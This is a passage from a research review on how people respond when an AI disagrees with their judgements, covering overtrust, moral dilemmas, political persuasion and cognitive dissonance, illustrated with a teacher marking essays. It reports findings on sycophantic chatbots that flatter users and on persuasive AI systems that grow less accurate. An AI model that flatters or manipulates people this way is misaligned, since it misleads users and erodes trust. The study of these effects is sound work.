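When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. In the online experiment, a talking humanoid robot was only slightly more influential than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box, with reversal rates of 68% and 65%.

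Participants could look at the photograph for as long as they liked, but the symbol that would have settled the question was no longer there. The dispute still had a right answer, but they had only their memory and their opinion of the robot to go on. Their memory helped a little, because they were less likely to reverse a correct answer than a wrong one. Participants who kept their answer had also been more confident in it from the start, but the robot's disagreement still lowered their confidence by 8 or 9 points.

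Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the robot didn't deserve the trust it received. But the participants had little chance to discover this, because they never found out which answers were correct. Those online also rated the robot as more capable of the task than themselves, and if they had been right, switching would often have been sensible. The study therefore shows more about how people respond to an AI they wrongly think is accurate than about how they respond to evidence.

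The participants in the drone study had no relevant training, and the task did not resemble real military targeting. Unlike them, most reviewers can also go back to the work they assessed: a radiologist can reopen the scan, and a teacher can reread the essay. But an examiner who grades a spoken language test without a recording would be in much the same position as the participants if an AI that had heard the test disputed a mark the next day.

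People may also rely on an AI when evidence exists elsewhere. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 participants across five experiments about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI model that the researchers chose because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

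According to pooled figures in an article by IBM Think, participants without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while those with access to it answered 9.2% correctly. In the first experiment, access to the AI cut the share of questions that people declined to answer from 36% to 6%. In the second main experiment, average confidence when no money was at stake rose from 29.6 without the AI to 75.9 with it.

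Small payments made participants more careful. In the same experiment, some gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They consulted the AI slightly less often and answered 17% of questions correctly, compared with 10% for participants who had the AI but no payments. But people with the same payments and no AI answered 33% correctly. Higher stakes might have a larger effect, but the experiments didn't test this.

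None of these participants recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, and many may not have had one, so the results don't show reviewers giving way in a dispute. Capraro told IBM Think that people usually combine a human adviser's opinion with their own, whereas these participants seemed to be outsourcing the judgement altogether. That comparison is uneven, because studies of human advice often ask people for their own numerical estimate first.

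The experiments are more useful as evidence about doubt. Watching the film would settle each question, but someone who is confident in the AI's answer has little reason to find the scene. Similarly, a teacher who is unsure about a date might change a mark as soon as she reads a confident note from an AI, when she would otherwise have looked the date up. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and its questions were deliberately obscure, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary marking.

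People may also fail to use evidence that is on the screen in front of them. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with help from an AI that made systematic errors. The researchers concluded that people accept an AI's output too readily, even when it is noticeably wrong. In the third experiment, participants who had worked with the biased AI kept making its errors after it was gone. As in the film experiments, these participants received the AI's answer while forming their own, but a reviewer who has already committed to an answer may look harder for reasons to keep it.

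A checkable claim helps a reviewer when she can see the evidence and looks at it. If the AI's note cites a page in the class textbook, the teacher can open the book and correct the mark without deciding how good the AI is. A quotation, which a rule for the ICLR feedback tool required, makes the passage easier to find. She still needs to compare the quotation with the book, because the AI can misquote it.

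## Disputes over judgement and values

The teacher can look up when the Suez Canal opened, but not whether the paragraph on Egypt is "developed" or "limited", or whether a pupil still learning English should lose marks for clumsy sentences. If an AI disputes either judgement, it can give reasons but no proof, so one might expect her to defend her view longer than she would defend the date.

An experiment on personal dilemmas supports that expectation. Other experiments, however, have found that AI systems change people's moral and political views quite easily.

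### An AI that disagrees about a personal dilemma

Atakan Atamer, Olivia Pinto and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave 482 US adults one of three hypothetical dilemmas with no objectively right answer. The dilemmas involved a conflict between a partner and the family, forgiving a partner who had cheated, and voicing a preference that differed from a group of friends' preference. Participants chose what to do and rated how strongly they believed in their choice. An AI then either agreed with their reasoning or challenged it. Afterwards, the researchers measured participants' confidence in their choice and their opinion of the AI.

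Participants became more confident when the AI agreed with them. When it disagreed, their confidence did not fall significantly, but they thought less of the AI. According to the university's account in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, they were more likely to see it as "machine-like", thought it less able to understand emotions, and were less interested in using it for similar conversations. Based on the research, which was published in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, Atamer warned developers that people may simply discount an AI that disagrees with them.

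It is hard to justify becoming more confident after agreement but no less confident after disagreement. Suppose the teacher is 70% sure that "limited" is the right level, and believes that the AI also picks the right level 70% of the time, independently of her. There are only two levels to choose from, so they will agree 58% of the time: 49% when both are right and 9% when both are wrong. If the AI agrees, her confidence should rise to 49/58, or about 84%. If it disagrees, either of them is equally likely to be right, and her confidence should fall to 50%. Her confidence before she sees the AI's view has to equal the average of the two results, weighted by how likely each one is:

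initial confidence = P(agree) × confidence after agreement + P(disagree) × confidence after disagreement

Here that is 0.58 × 0.84 + 0.42 × 0.50, or about 0.70. If her confidence rose after agreement and stayed at 70% after disagreement, she could expect to become surer of her marks just by consulting the AI. A teacher who thinks the AI's opinion is worthless can reasonably ignore its objections, but then she should ignore its support too.

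However, the Michigan participants may have used "confident" to mean that they felt comfortable with a decision, such as forgiving a partner, rather than to estimate a probability. Encouragement can make people more comfortable without telling them anything new. A fall may also be real even if it is not statistically significant.

The same imbalance appears where there is a right answer. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed a health problem with help from an AI that spoke its answers. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points on the rating scale when the AI agreed and fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed. The average fall was small, but individual responses varied. Some participants became moderately less sure of their diagnosis, while others adopted the AI's diagnosis and were about as confident in it as they had been in their own. *More Isn't Always Better* found a milder imbalance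 in predictions about income, reoffending and dating. Confidence rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points when a panel of AIs was unanimous and fell by about 0.2 when the panel split, although the AIs in a split panel were disagreeing with one another and not necessarily with the participant.

The Michigan result is not good evidence that values make people unusually stubborn. It also concerns confidence, so it does not show that nobody changed their judgement.

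These dilemmas also differ from a reviewer's work. People are entitled to decide for themselves whether they could live with a partner who cheated, and an AI that has never met the partner has little to add. The teacher is judging somebody else's essay under a mark scheme she didn't write, so she has less right to insist on her own preference, and she may be aware of this.

### Why people might resist

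*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. The teacher might therefore let an AI correct a date but feel that judging an argument requires a human reader. Psychologists use the term "negative machine heuristic" for the belief that machines lack intuition and can't make subjective decisions.

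This belief may be weaker with chatbots than with older systems. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes Penn State research in which people relied less on the heuristic when a chatbot was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. People can also distrust a machine and follow it anyway. *ロンドン大学シティ研究：否定的感情を持つ人でもAI助言に影響* (HeadTopics), a Japanese news summary, covers three investment experiments by Andreas Kappes and colleagues in London with more than 1,250 people. Most preferred human advice, but when they could revise their decisions, AI advice influenced them about as much as human advice did. Investment is a fairly objective task, so the result might not hold for moral questions. However, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues,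 2025) reports a similar conclusion about persuasive messages.

Distrust of machines also can't fully explain the Michigan results. If participants had thought an AI unfit to comment on relationships, its agreement should not have made them more confident, but it did. They seem to have decided how much the AI understood after they saw whether it agreed with them.

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward offered an explanation that fits this better. They used the term "naive realism" for people's sense that they see the world as it is. Someone who feels this way expects any reasonable, well-informed person to agree, and so takes disagreement as a sign that the other side is ignorant, irrational or biased. A teacher who finds it obvious that the paragraph is limited will look for faults in the AI before she questions her own reading.

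People seem to judge chatbots partly by whether the chatbots agree with them. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports on three experiments, published as a preprint, in which people regarded chatbots that flattered them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated models that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. The correlations between participants' opinions and their trust in a model were between 0.2 and 0.3, so this was a tendency with many exceptions. It may also be reasonable rather than biased. If reviewers have good grounds for their opinion, an AI that contradicts it is more likely to be a poor judge, and they are right to trust it a little less. They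 go wrong if they treat the disagreement as conclusive and stop reading the AI's response.

Moral disputes are more complicated because people differ over whether moral questions have right answers. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics*, told participants that someone disagreed with them and asked whether one of the two must be mistaken. Participants treated many moral claims as nearly as objective as factual ones, and much more objective than matters of taste, but their answers varied by moral issue and by person.

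It isn't obvious whether reviewers are easier to persuade when they believe a question of values has a correct answer or when they see it as a matter of taste. Two teachers who differ on this might both leave a disputed mark at 12. A teacher who believes there is a correct policy on marking second-language writers has a reason to listen to the AI, since she could be wrong, but also a reason to think less of an AI that gets the policy wrong. A colleague who sees the policy as a matter of taste has no error to concede and no reason to hold the disagreement against the AI.

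Linda Skitka and her colleagues have found that people with moral convictions are less willing to defer to authorities or go along with a majority. A moral conviction is an attitude that someone experiences as a matter of fundamental right and wrong, not just as a strong preference. A teacher who believes it is wrong to penalise a child for her first language, or wrong to give her marks that other pupils had to earn, would therefore give little weight to an AI's reputation as a good marker. But most marking disputes don't involve convictions of this kind. Whether a paragraph is "developed" is a judgement about quality, and few teachers would feel they had betrayed a principle by changing their minds about it.

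The Michigan account doesn't test these explanations against each other, and they suggest different remedies. If reviewers think that machines can't judge quality, evidence of how well the system marks might help. If they take disagreement as bias, the same evidence could look like propaganda for a system they already distrust, and it may be better to show them the disputed passage before they know the AI's view of it. Neither remedy is likely to do much to change a moral conviction.

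### When AI does change moral and political views

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, used the dilemma of whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers showed people one of these answers and then asked for their own judgement. People tended to agree with the answer they had read, even if they knew it came from a chatbot. HeadTopics reports that 80% of participants in what is evidently the same experiment said the advice had not affected their judgement.

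The inconsistent advice influenced participants, which suggests that people don't resist an AI's moral advice on principle. But these participants saw the advice before they gave a judgement, so the AI wasn't disputing anything they had said, and many may have had no settled view of the dilemma. In the Japanese experiment on similar dilemmas, ChatGPT's advice changed answers to the version that divided people but not to the one on which most of them already agreed. Advice seems to have the most effect when people are undecided, so it may have less effect on a reviewer who has just written down a mark and has at least partly decided.

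Political persuasion is a harder test because people usually already have opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with AI systems shifted attitudes on a wide range of political issues. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

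The 2025 work also found that the most persuasive systems tended to make the most factual claims in a conversation, and that methods which made the systems more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A political opinion rests partly on beliefs about facts, such as what a policy costs or whom it helps, and an AI can change the opinion by changing those beliefs. The same could happen in a marking dispute. If the AI points out that the paragraph on Egypt contains three pieces of specific evidence, and the teacher had noticed only one, she can check the count and may move the paragraph from "limited" to "developed" without changing what she thinks those words mean.

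These experiments measure how far attitudes move on a scale, usually relative to a control group. An average shift of a few points can come from changes that would not count as a switch in a dispute, such as many people softening their views slightly without changing sides, or the AI pushing people further towards a side they already favoured.

The way an AI disagrees may also affect how people feel about it afterwards. Hruschka and Appel (2026) ran two online experiments in which 1,035 US adults had brief political conversations with a chatbot, and concluded that such conversations can reduce polarisation. When the chatbot practised active listening, participants' feelings towards their political opponents improved more, and they showed more intellectual humility and were more willing to talk again with people or AI systems that held opposing opinions. In the Michigan study, disagreement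 made people less keen to return to the AI. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that listening caused the difference, but they suggest that people don't always react badly when an AI disagrees with them.

Making an AI less agreeable may not be enough to change people's minds. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with AI personas that differed in sycophancy, meaning how readily they agreed with or flattered the user. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. Their average confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. If contradiction reliably made people reconsider, the less agreeable personas should have produced more changes, though the study could have missed a small difference. Stanford University (2026) reports that people prefer agreeable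 AIs for advice on personal conflicts.

Acceptance can also depend on which verdict the AI gives. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments on indirect reciprocity, which means deciding whether to help people based on how they have treated others. Participants read about an employee who refused to help a colleague with a bad reputation. Theorists often regard such a refusal as justified because it discourages free-riding, but most participants rated it as close to neutral.

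In the first experiment, participants then saw a human or AI manager's verdict that the refusal was good or bad. They accepted human and AI verdicts about equally, but were somewhat less willing to accept negative verdicts than positive ones. In the second experiment, they saw two managers who disagreed. Participants preferred the AI's verdict when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. They had no clear preference when the AI condemned it and the human approved, or when both managers were human or both were AIs.

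The researchers suggest that a human who approves of the refusal may seem to endorse revenge, while an AI that gives the same verdict seems to be applying a rule impersonally. They did not measure what participants thought of the managers' motives, and the preference appeared in only one of four conditions, so it needs to be replicated. Most participants were also close to neutral, so these weren't disputes with a reviewer. Still, the result is a reason to test an AI's moral objections in both directions. A teacher might accept that she had been too harsh on a pupil but resent being told that she had been too kind, or the other way round, and a study in which the AI always argued for higher marks would not reveal the difference.

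### Do people accept checkable disputes more readily?

They probably do. The best direct evidence comes from an experiment in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), in which 304 people in the United States each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. The claims were drawn from questions that people had searched for online, and the opinions came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Participants acted as fact-checkers for the claims and as members of a discussion board for the opinions.

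The experiment used a reviewer-first design. Participants moved a slider between 0 and 100 to rate how likely a claim was to be true, or how much they agreed with an opinion, and could not leave it at 50. They then read an AI's response and set the slider again, with their earlier answer marked on it. For factual claims, the AI always gave the correct answer, but participants weren't told that it would. For opinions, it supported them half the time and opposed them the other half.

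| Measure | Factual claims | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| On the AI's side before reading its response | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| On the AI's side afterwards | 80.0% | 65.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's side (points) | 15.4 | 10.9 |
| Influence that participants thought the AI had (0–100) | 66.6 | 54.5 |

Agreement with the AI rose by 16.7 percentage points on factual claims and 15.2 points on opinions, but participants started out disagreeing with it on only 36.7% of the factual claims, compared with half of the opinions. If nobody had moved away from the AI's side, these gains would mean that people switched in 45% of factual disputes and 30% of disputes over opinions. Some people did move away, so both switch rates must have been higher. Wu and colleagues confirm that the rate was lower for opinions. In their statistical model, which allowed for how strongly people held their first view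 and whether they thought the AI agreed with them, the odds of changing sides on an opinion were about a fifth of the odds on a factual claim.

Participants often moved towards the AI's position on both factual and opinion questions. Overall, they switched to its side in about 48% of disputes and moved part of the way in another 21%. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that people dismiss an AI that disagrees with them, and it suggests that the Michigan result depends on the personal dilemmas, the wording of the AI's challenge or the use of confidence as the measure.

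It is less clear how much of the gap between facts and opinions arises because facts can be checked. The AI was always right about the facts, so everyone who disagreed with it was wrong. People often hold wrong answers less firmly than right ones, as they did in the drone experiment, so the AI was well placed to win these disputes. An AI that made errors might have been less persuasive, and the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted a false correction just as easily. The researchers also excluded ten people who scored below 50% on the facts. If they calculated those scores from the final answers, they may have removed some of the people who most often rejected the AI's corrections.

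Participants were probably less certain about the facts than about their opinions, and the statistical model could not fully adjust for this. The researchers had picked claims that weren't common knowledge, and people were right only 63% of the time before they saw the AI's response, compared with 50% for guessing. The model took account of the first slider position, but the slider meant different things in the two tasks. Someone at 75 on a factual claim thinks there is a one in four chance that it is false, while someone at 75 on an opinion mostly agrees with it and may be entirely certain of how far they agree.

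The stakes also differed, because participants could earn a $1.60 bonus for accuracy on the factual claims but nothing for their opinions. The bonus gave them a financial reason to take corrections of fact seriously. It was small, but in the film-question experiments a few cents per answer were enough to change how people used an AI.

Wu and colleagues tried to equalise the evidence that the AI supplied in the two tasks. Short responses in both contained one source and one key fact, and detailed ones contained at least two of each plus some statistics. Across the two tasks, a detailed response raised the odds of changing sides by a factor of about 2.4, so giving factual objections more support than moral ones would be enough to produce a gap. Even with equal numbers of facts, however, a source that names the host city of the 2016 Olympics settles the question, while a statistic about a policy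 leaves room for argument. Part of this difference is what makes a dispute checkable, and no experimenter could remove it. But the participants don't seem to have done much checking. The median session lasted 32 minutes for 25 trials, or little more than a minute for each claim, including two ratings and the AI's response. Participants may have been more willing to accept factual answers because such answers could be checked, without actually checking them.

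Misreading also affects any measure of acceptance. In almost 10% of trials, participants misread which side the AI had taken. In 19%, they moved away from its actual position, and misreading explained some of these cases. A teacher may likewise appear to reject an AI's long note on her marking because she has misunderstood it.

In a University of Maryland thesis, Conway (2025) attempted a similar comparison, using ChatGPT to challenge 15 people's belief in widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and 10 other people's opinion about the best musical genre. Groups this small could reveal only a very large difference. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because many people treat election fraud, a question of fact, as a question of loyalty.

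Comparing results from separate studies is much less informative than a comparison within one.

| Study | What was in dispute | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Findings on X-rays of dogs | Switched in 5% of disputes |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Symbols seen briefly | Switched in 58% (laboratory) and 67% (online) |
| *As Confidence Aligns* | Predictions | Switched in at least 62% |
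| Yi and colleagues | Diagnoses of ear disease | Switched in 79% |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Opinions | Changed their rating in 37% of discussions |
| Michigan experiment | Personal dilemmas | No significant fall in confidence |

The figure for *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) comes from its report that participants moved from disagreement to agreement with the AI in 19% of cases and ended in disagreement in 12%. Whether the AI seems to win more disputes about facts or about opinions depends on which factual study is chosen, since the ear doctors' 79% is far above the 37% for opinions and the radiologists' 5% is far below it. The four studies with right answers differ from one another by far more than any plausible gap between facts and opinions, because their participants differed in skill, in how sure they were and in what they could see when they revised their answers. The 37%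 is also not a switch rate, since it includes discussions in which the AI agreed and changes in either direction. The conspiracy-belief experiments show that a factual dispute can be hard to win, as most believers still leaned towards the theory afterwards.

None of this research compares how professional reviewers respond to the different kinds of dispute. Wu and colleagues' participants only pretended to be fact-checkers, and the radiologists and ear doctors dealt only with diagnoses. The gap could be wider or narrower for a working teacher than for the online participants. She is trained to apply the mark scheme and might defend her reading of it more stubbornly than an online participant defends an opinion from Reddit. But she also knows that colleagues would sometimes award a different level, so an objection to her choice of "limited" may surprise her less than a claim that she has got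 a date wrong.

A direct test would not be hard to design. Examiners could mark a set of essays, record how sure they were of each decision, and then receive notes of equal length that disputed a fact in some essays and a level in others. Some of the factual objections would need to be false, and a panel would need to agree beforehand which levels were defensible for each paragraph. Without the panel, nobody could tell whether an examiner who rejected an objection to a level was stubborn or right. An examiner who perfectly followed Ofqual's rules for reviewing marks would accept every sound factual objection but still reject most objections to her judgement.

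## Disputes that arrive after the reviewer has decided

Suppose a teacher has already given an essay a 12 when an AI sends a note disputing the mark. Cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957, is the best-known account of how people behave in this position. It predicts that the teacher will often find a way to keep her mark. But the evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests, and simpler explanations can account for much of the same behaviour.

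### What the theory predicts

In Festinger's theory, two beliefs are dissonant if one implies the opposite of the other. "I mark carefully" and "I gave this essay the wrong mark" seem to be dissonant in this sense. Dissonance is unpleasant, so people try to reduce it. Beliefs about one's own actions matter most here because actions are hard to undo. The teacher can quickly change her opinion of the essay, but she has already written 12 on it and handed it back.

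Dissonance is stronger when the beliefs are important to the person and when a larger share of the relevant beliefs conflict with what she has done:

share in conflict = conflicting beliefs / (conflicting beliefs + supporting beliefs)

Each belief counts according to its importance. Suppose the teacher's reasons for giving a 12 have a total weight of 5 and the AI's objection has a weight of 3. Then 3/8 of the total weight conflicts with her mark. If she changed the mark to 14 but still believed her original reasons, the objection would support the new mark and her reasons would conflict with it, so the share in conflict would rise to 5/8. The weights are invented, but the example shows why the theory doesn't predict that reviewers will give way to every objection.

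Changing the mark would relieve her discomfort only if she also came to see the essay differently. Instead, she could look for more reasons to support the 12. If she rereads the essay and notices a weak introduction, with a weight of 2, the share in conflict falls from 3/8 to 3/10. She could also play down the issue by telling herself that two marks on one piece of homework won't affect anyone's final grade. Or she could discredit the AI by deciding that it rewards long paragraphs, which would reduce the weight of its objection.

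Any of these may also be good reviewing. The introduction may really be weak, and the AI may really favour long paragraphs. The theory adds a motive. It predicts that the teacher will look harder for faults in the essay after the objection than before, and that she won't look as hard for strengths.

Festinger also expected disagreement between people to cause more dissonance when the other person seemed knowledgeable, and less when plain facts supported one's own view. If the same is true of machines, an objection will be more uncomfortable when the AI seems knowledgeable. That discomfort gives the reviewer more reason to reconsider, but also more reason to find fault with the AI.

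### The classic experiments

Jack Brehm tested dissonance theory in a 1956 free-choice experiment. Women rated several household products, then chose one of two to take home. When they rated the products again, they tended to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if they had originally rated the two about equally. According to the theory, this shift made them more comfortable with giving up a product that also had good points. A teacher who hesitates between "limited" and "developed" may likewise find the paragraph more clearly limited once she has picked that level. An AI that argues for "developed" the next day would then face more resistance than it would have before she decided.

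Festinger and James Carlsmith published the other classic experiment in 1959. Students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and the researchers then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Those who received $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who received $20. According to the theory, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while students who lied for $1 could feel better about it by deciding that the tasks had been fairly interesting. Psychologists call this design induced compliance, because the researchers get people to act against their attitudes. In most later versions, researchers asked people to write an essay for a position they opposed, and varied how free they felt to refuse instead of how much they were paid.

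Daryl Bem proposed, without appealing to discomfort, that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behavior, as an outsider would. According to this self-perception theory, a student paid $1 to praise a task concludes that he must have liked it, while one paid $20 can attribute the praise to the money. When Bem described the experiment to other people, their guesses about the students' attitudes followed the same pattern. On this account, a teacher who has forgotten the details of an essay might take the 12 she gave it as evidence that it was mediocre.

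Some later experiments looked for the discomfort itself. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, cite one by Elliot and Devine (1994) in which people felt uncomfortable after acting against their attitudes and less uncomfortable once they had changed those attitudes. Bem's theory does not predict this. However, the study's two experiments averaged only 10 and 24 people per condition.

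Free-choice studies also have a statistical problem, which Keith Chen and Jane Risen described in 2010. Suppose someone rates a toaster and a radio at 6 each, but because ratings are imprecise, her real preferences are 7 for one and 5 for the other. She chooses the one she prefers, and if she then rates both more accurately, the chosen product gets a 7 and the rejected one a 5. The gap has grown from 0 to 2, but her preferences haven't changed. Chen and Risen showed that the gap also grew when people rated everything twice before choosing, so the choice could not have caused it.

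Researchers responded with designs that avoid the problem. Some subtracted the gap found in people who chose only after rating the options twice. Others had people make a "blind" choice between options they couldn't identify, so the choice couldn't reveal their preferences. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled the corrected studies in 2021 and concluded that choosing does change preferences. Doubts about the older work remain. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a plan for a cross-cultural study, cites them as a reason to use induced-compliance data instead.

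### The 2024 replication

The induced-compliance data also have problems. Vaidis and colleagues based their replication on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper. In that experiment, 30 students wrote essays in groups of ten, and most had the unwelcome task of arguing for a campus alcohol ban. It found an effect several times the typical size in social psychology. The replication involved 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some wrote an essay against their own attitude after being reminded that they were free to refuse, some were instructed to write one, and some wrote on a neutral topic.

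The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their attitudes more, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. But the free and instructed groups did not differ significantly. Both ended up less opposed to the position they had argued for than people who had written a neutral essay.

Critics pointed out that people in the instructed group had still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), members of the replication team replied that researchers in nine earlier studies had found even stronger feelings of freedom in their low-choice groups and had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that participants who felt freer had changed their attitudes more after arguing against their own view. That fits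 the theory, but it could also be because people with strong attitudes feel less free to write against them and are less likely to change them.

The dispute is hard to resolve because dissonance theory allows so many outcomes. If attitudes don't change, a defender can say that people reduced their dissonance in another way, such as deciding the issue was trivial. Sleegers and colleagues warn that such explanations could make the theory impossible to refute. They don't claim to have disproved it, and they note that they tested only one type of experiment. But none of the earlier induced-compliance studies they list averaged more than 70 people per condition, and many averaged about ten, compared with 1,274 in the replication. A commentary on the failed replication, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, looks for evidence outside psychology, including research on military conscription and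 fraternity hazing.

The failed prediction also counts against Bem, who would expect people to learn more about their attitudes from what they did freely than from what they were told to do. A simpler possibility is that people persuade themselves by thinking of arguments. If so, a teacher who has to write the best case for the AI's mark of 14 may move towards it even if she had no choice about writing it. This would need testing on reviewers, since the replication's participants weren't reviewing anything, but it is at least as well supported as the idea that a freely chosen mark is harder to give up.

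### What studies with AI have found

Research on AI advice mostly concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that agrees with what one already thinks. *What's the Difference?* describes an experiment by Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) in which mental-health professionals and students read about a patient, made a preliminary diagnosis, and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI triage system, meant to help decide what care a patient needs. Participants trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis.

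The acceptance result is not surprising, since a psychologist can accept advice that matches her diagnosis without changing anything. The trust ratings are more informative, but it can be reasonable for people to trust an AI more when it agrees with them, as with chatbots that share their opinions.

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, studied "false confirmation", in which an AI's mistake reinforces a similar mistake in the reviewer's first judgement. Twenty-eight pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI's figure on the screen.

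They compared cases in which the AI's figure was within 15 percentage points of the expert's original, inaccurate estimate with cases in which it was further away. They then calculated how well each figure predicted the expert's final estimate.

| | AI close to the first estimate | AI far from the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's figure | 0.60 | 0.43 |
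| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts seemed to give the AI more weight, and were more confident, when it shared their error. But a "close" case counted only if the first estimate, the final estimate and the AI's figure all erred in the same direction, while a "far" case didn't have to meet this condition. Selecting cases partly by the final estimate can produce a difference unrelated to how people use advice.

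Ordinary inconsistency could also distort a second measure in the study, which is similar to the weight of advice. It divides how far the expert moved from her first estimate by the sum of that movement and her remaining distance from the AI's figure. The measure averaged 0.55 for close advice and 0.49 for distant advice. Suppose an expert first says 40%, ignores the AI and says 47% two weeks later because she reads the image slightly differently. If the AI had said 45%, the measure would be 7/9, or 0.78, as though she had largely followed it. If the AI had said 80%, it would be 7/40, or about 0.18. Like the middle-ear study, this study had no control group to show how much of the apparent influence was ordinary inconsistency.

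The experts may also have forgotten their first estimates after two weeks, so the study is better evidence about how people treat advice that fits the way they see an image than about how they defend a judgment they have already made. Half the readings had a ten-second timer. Under the timer, experts relied on the AI more overall, and their use of its advice depended less on how close it was to their own estimates, although the researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also reports that pathologists gave an AI's advice about half the weight on average, and more when short of time.

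Agreement from an AI can be more dangerous than a dispute, because it gives the reviewer no reason to look again. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk that ear infections would return. When the AI confirmed a wrong judgement, almost none of the doctors revised it, and these cases made up two-thirds of the errors in the study. Rosbach and colleagues also describe research by Nazaretsky and colleagues, which found that teachers were reluctant to accept an AI's advice when it contradicted what they believed about their students.

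*What's the Difference?*, the self-diagnosis experiment with spoken advice, compares agreement and contradiction most directly. Eighty-one people each read eight descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses for each. The AI supported their choice in half the cases and recommended another diagnosis in the rest, regardless of which diagnosis was more plausible. Participants changed their answer 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Their final decisions took an average of 6.0 seconds after contradiction and 2.7 seconds after agreement. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference.

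Confidence rose much more after the AI agreed with people than it fell after the AI contradicted them, which the researchers see as a sign of confirmation bias. But sensible people would show part of this difference too, if they could switch to the AI's answer. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and any wrong answer is equally likely to be either of the two wrong diagnoses. They are then right 92% of the time when they agree, and the AI is right 67% of the time when they disagree. A person who switches should therefore be slightly more confident in her new answer (67%) than she was in her old one (60%), even though the AI contradicted her.

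In the experiment, people who switched became slightly more confident, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. People who kept their diagnosis after the AI contradicted it are a better test. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than the average rise after agreement. This looks more like confirmation bias, although people who keep their answer may be those who thought least of the AI's advice in that case. It does not look like a strong defensive reaction, because if the objection had driven people to find new support for their diagnosis, they might have ended up at least as sure as before.

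### Dissonance, confirmation bias or reasonable doubt?

A teacher who keeps her 12 may be avoiding discomfort, may be reading the evidence in favour of her own view, or may have good reason to think that the AI is wrong. Her final mark won't show which. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, provide a formula that makes the difficulty clear. It describes someone choosing between two answers, who combines the evidence, the AI's advice and her prior belief:

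final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

If all three exponents are 1, the reviewer is combining her information correctly. Rastogi and colleagues describe confirmation bias as giving too much weight to the prior belief, so that γ is greater than 1. In anchoring, where a person stays too close to the first answer she sees, β is greater than 1 and the AI's advice has too much influence.

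Suppose the teacher has read the paragraph and thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that it is limited. For simplicity, these odds serve as her prior. An AI that is right 80% of the time then says "developed", which is 4 to 1 evidence the other way. If she combined the two correctly, they would cancel out and she would end at 50%. With γ at 1.5, she treats her prior odds as 8 to 1 and ends at 2 to 1, or 67%, in favour of "limited". But an unbiased teacher who thinks the AI is right only two-thirds of the time would also end at 67%.

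Researchers can tell these two teachers apart by looking at cases where the AI agrees with them. If the AI also answers "limited", the biased teacher's confidence rises to 97% and the sceptic's to only 89%. Researchers can't make this comparison if they show reviewers only objections.

Dissonance depends on the reviewer's discomfort and on what she has committed herself to, so distinguishing it from the other explanations takes a different kind of test.

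| Situation | Dissonance | Confirmation bias | Reasonable discounting |
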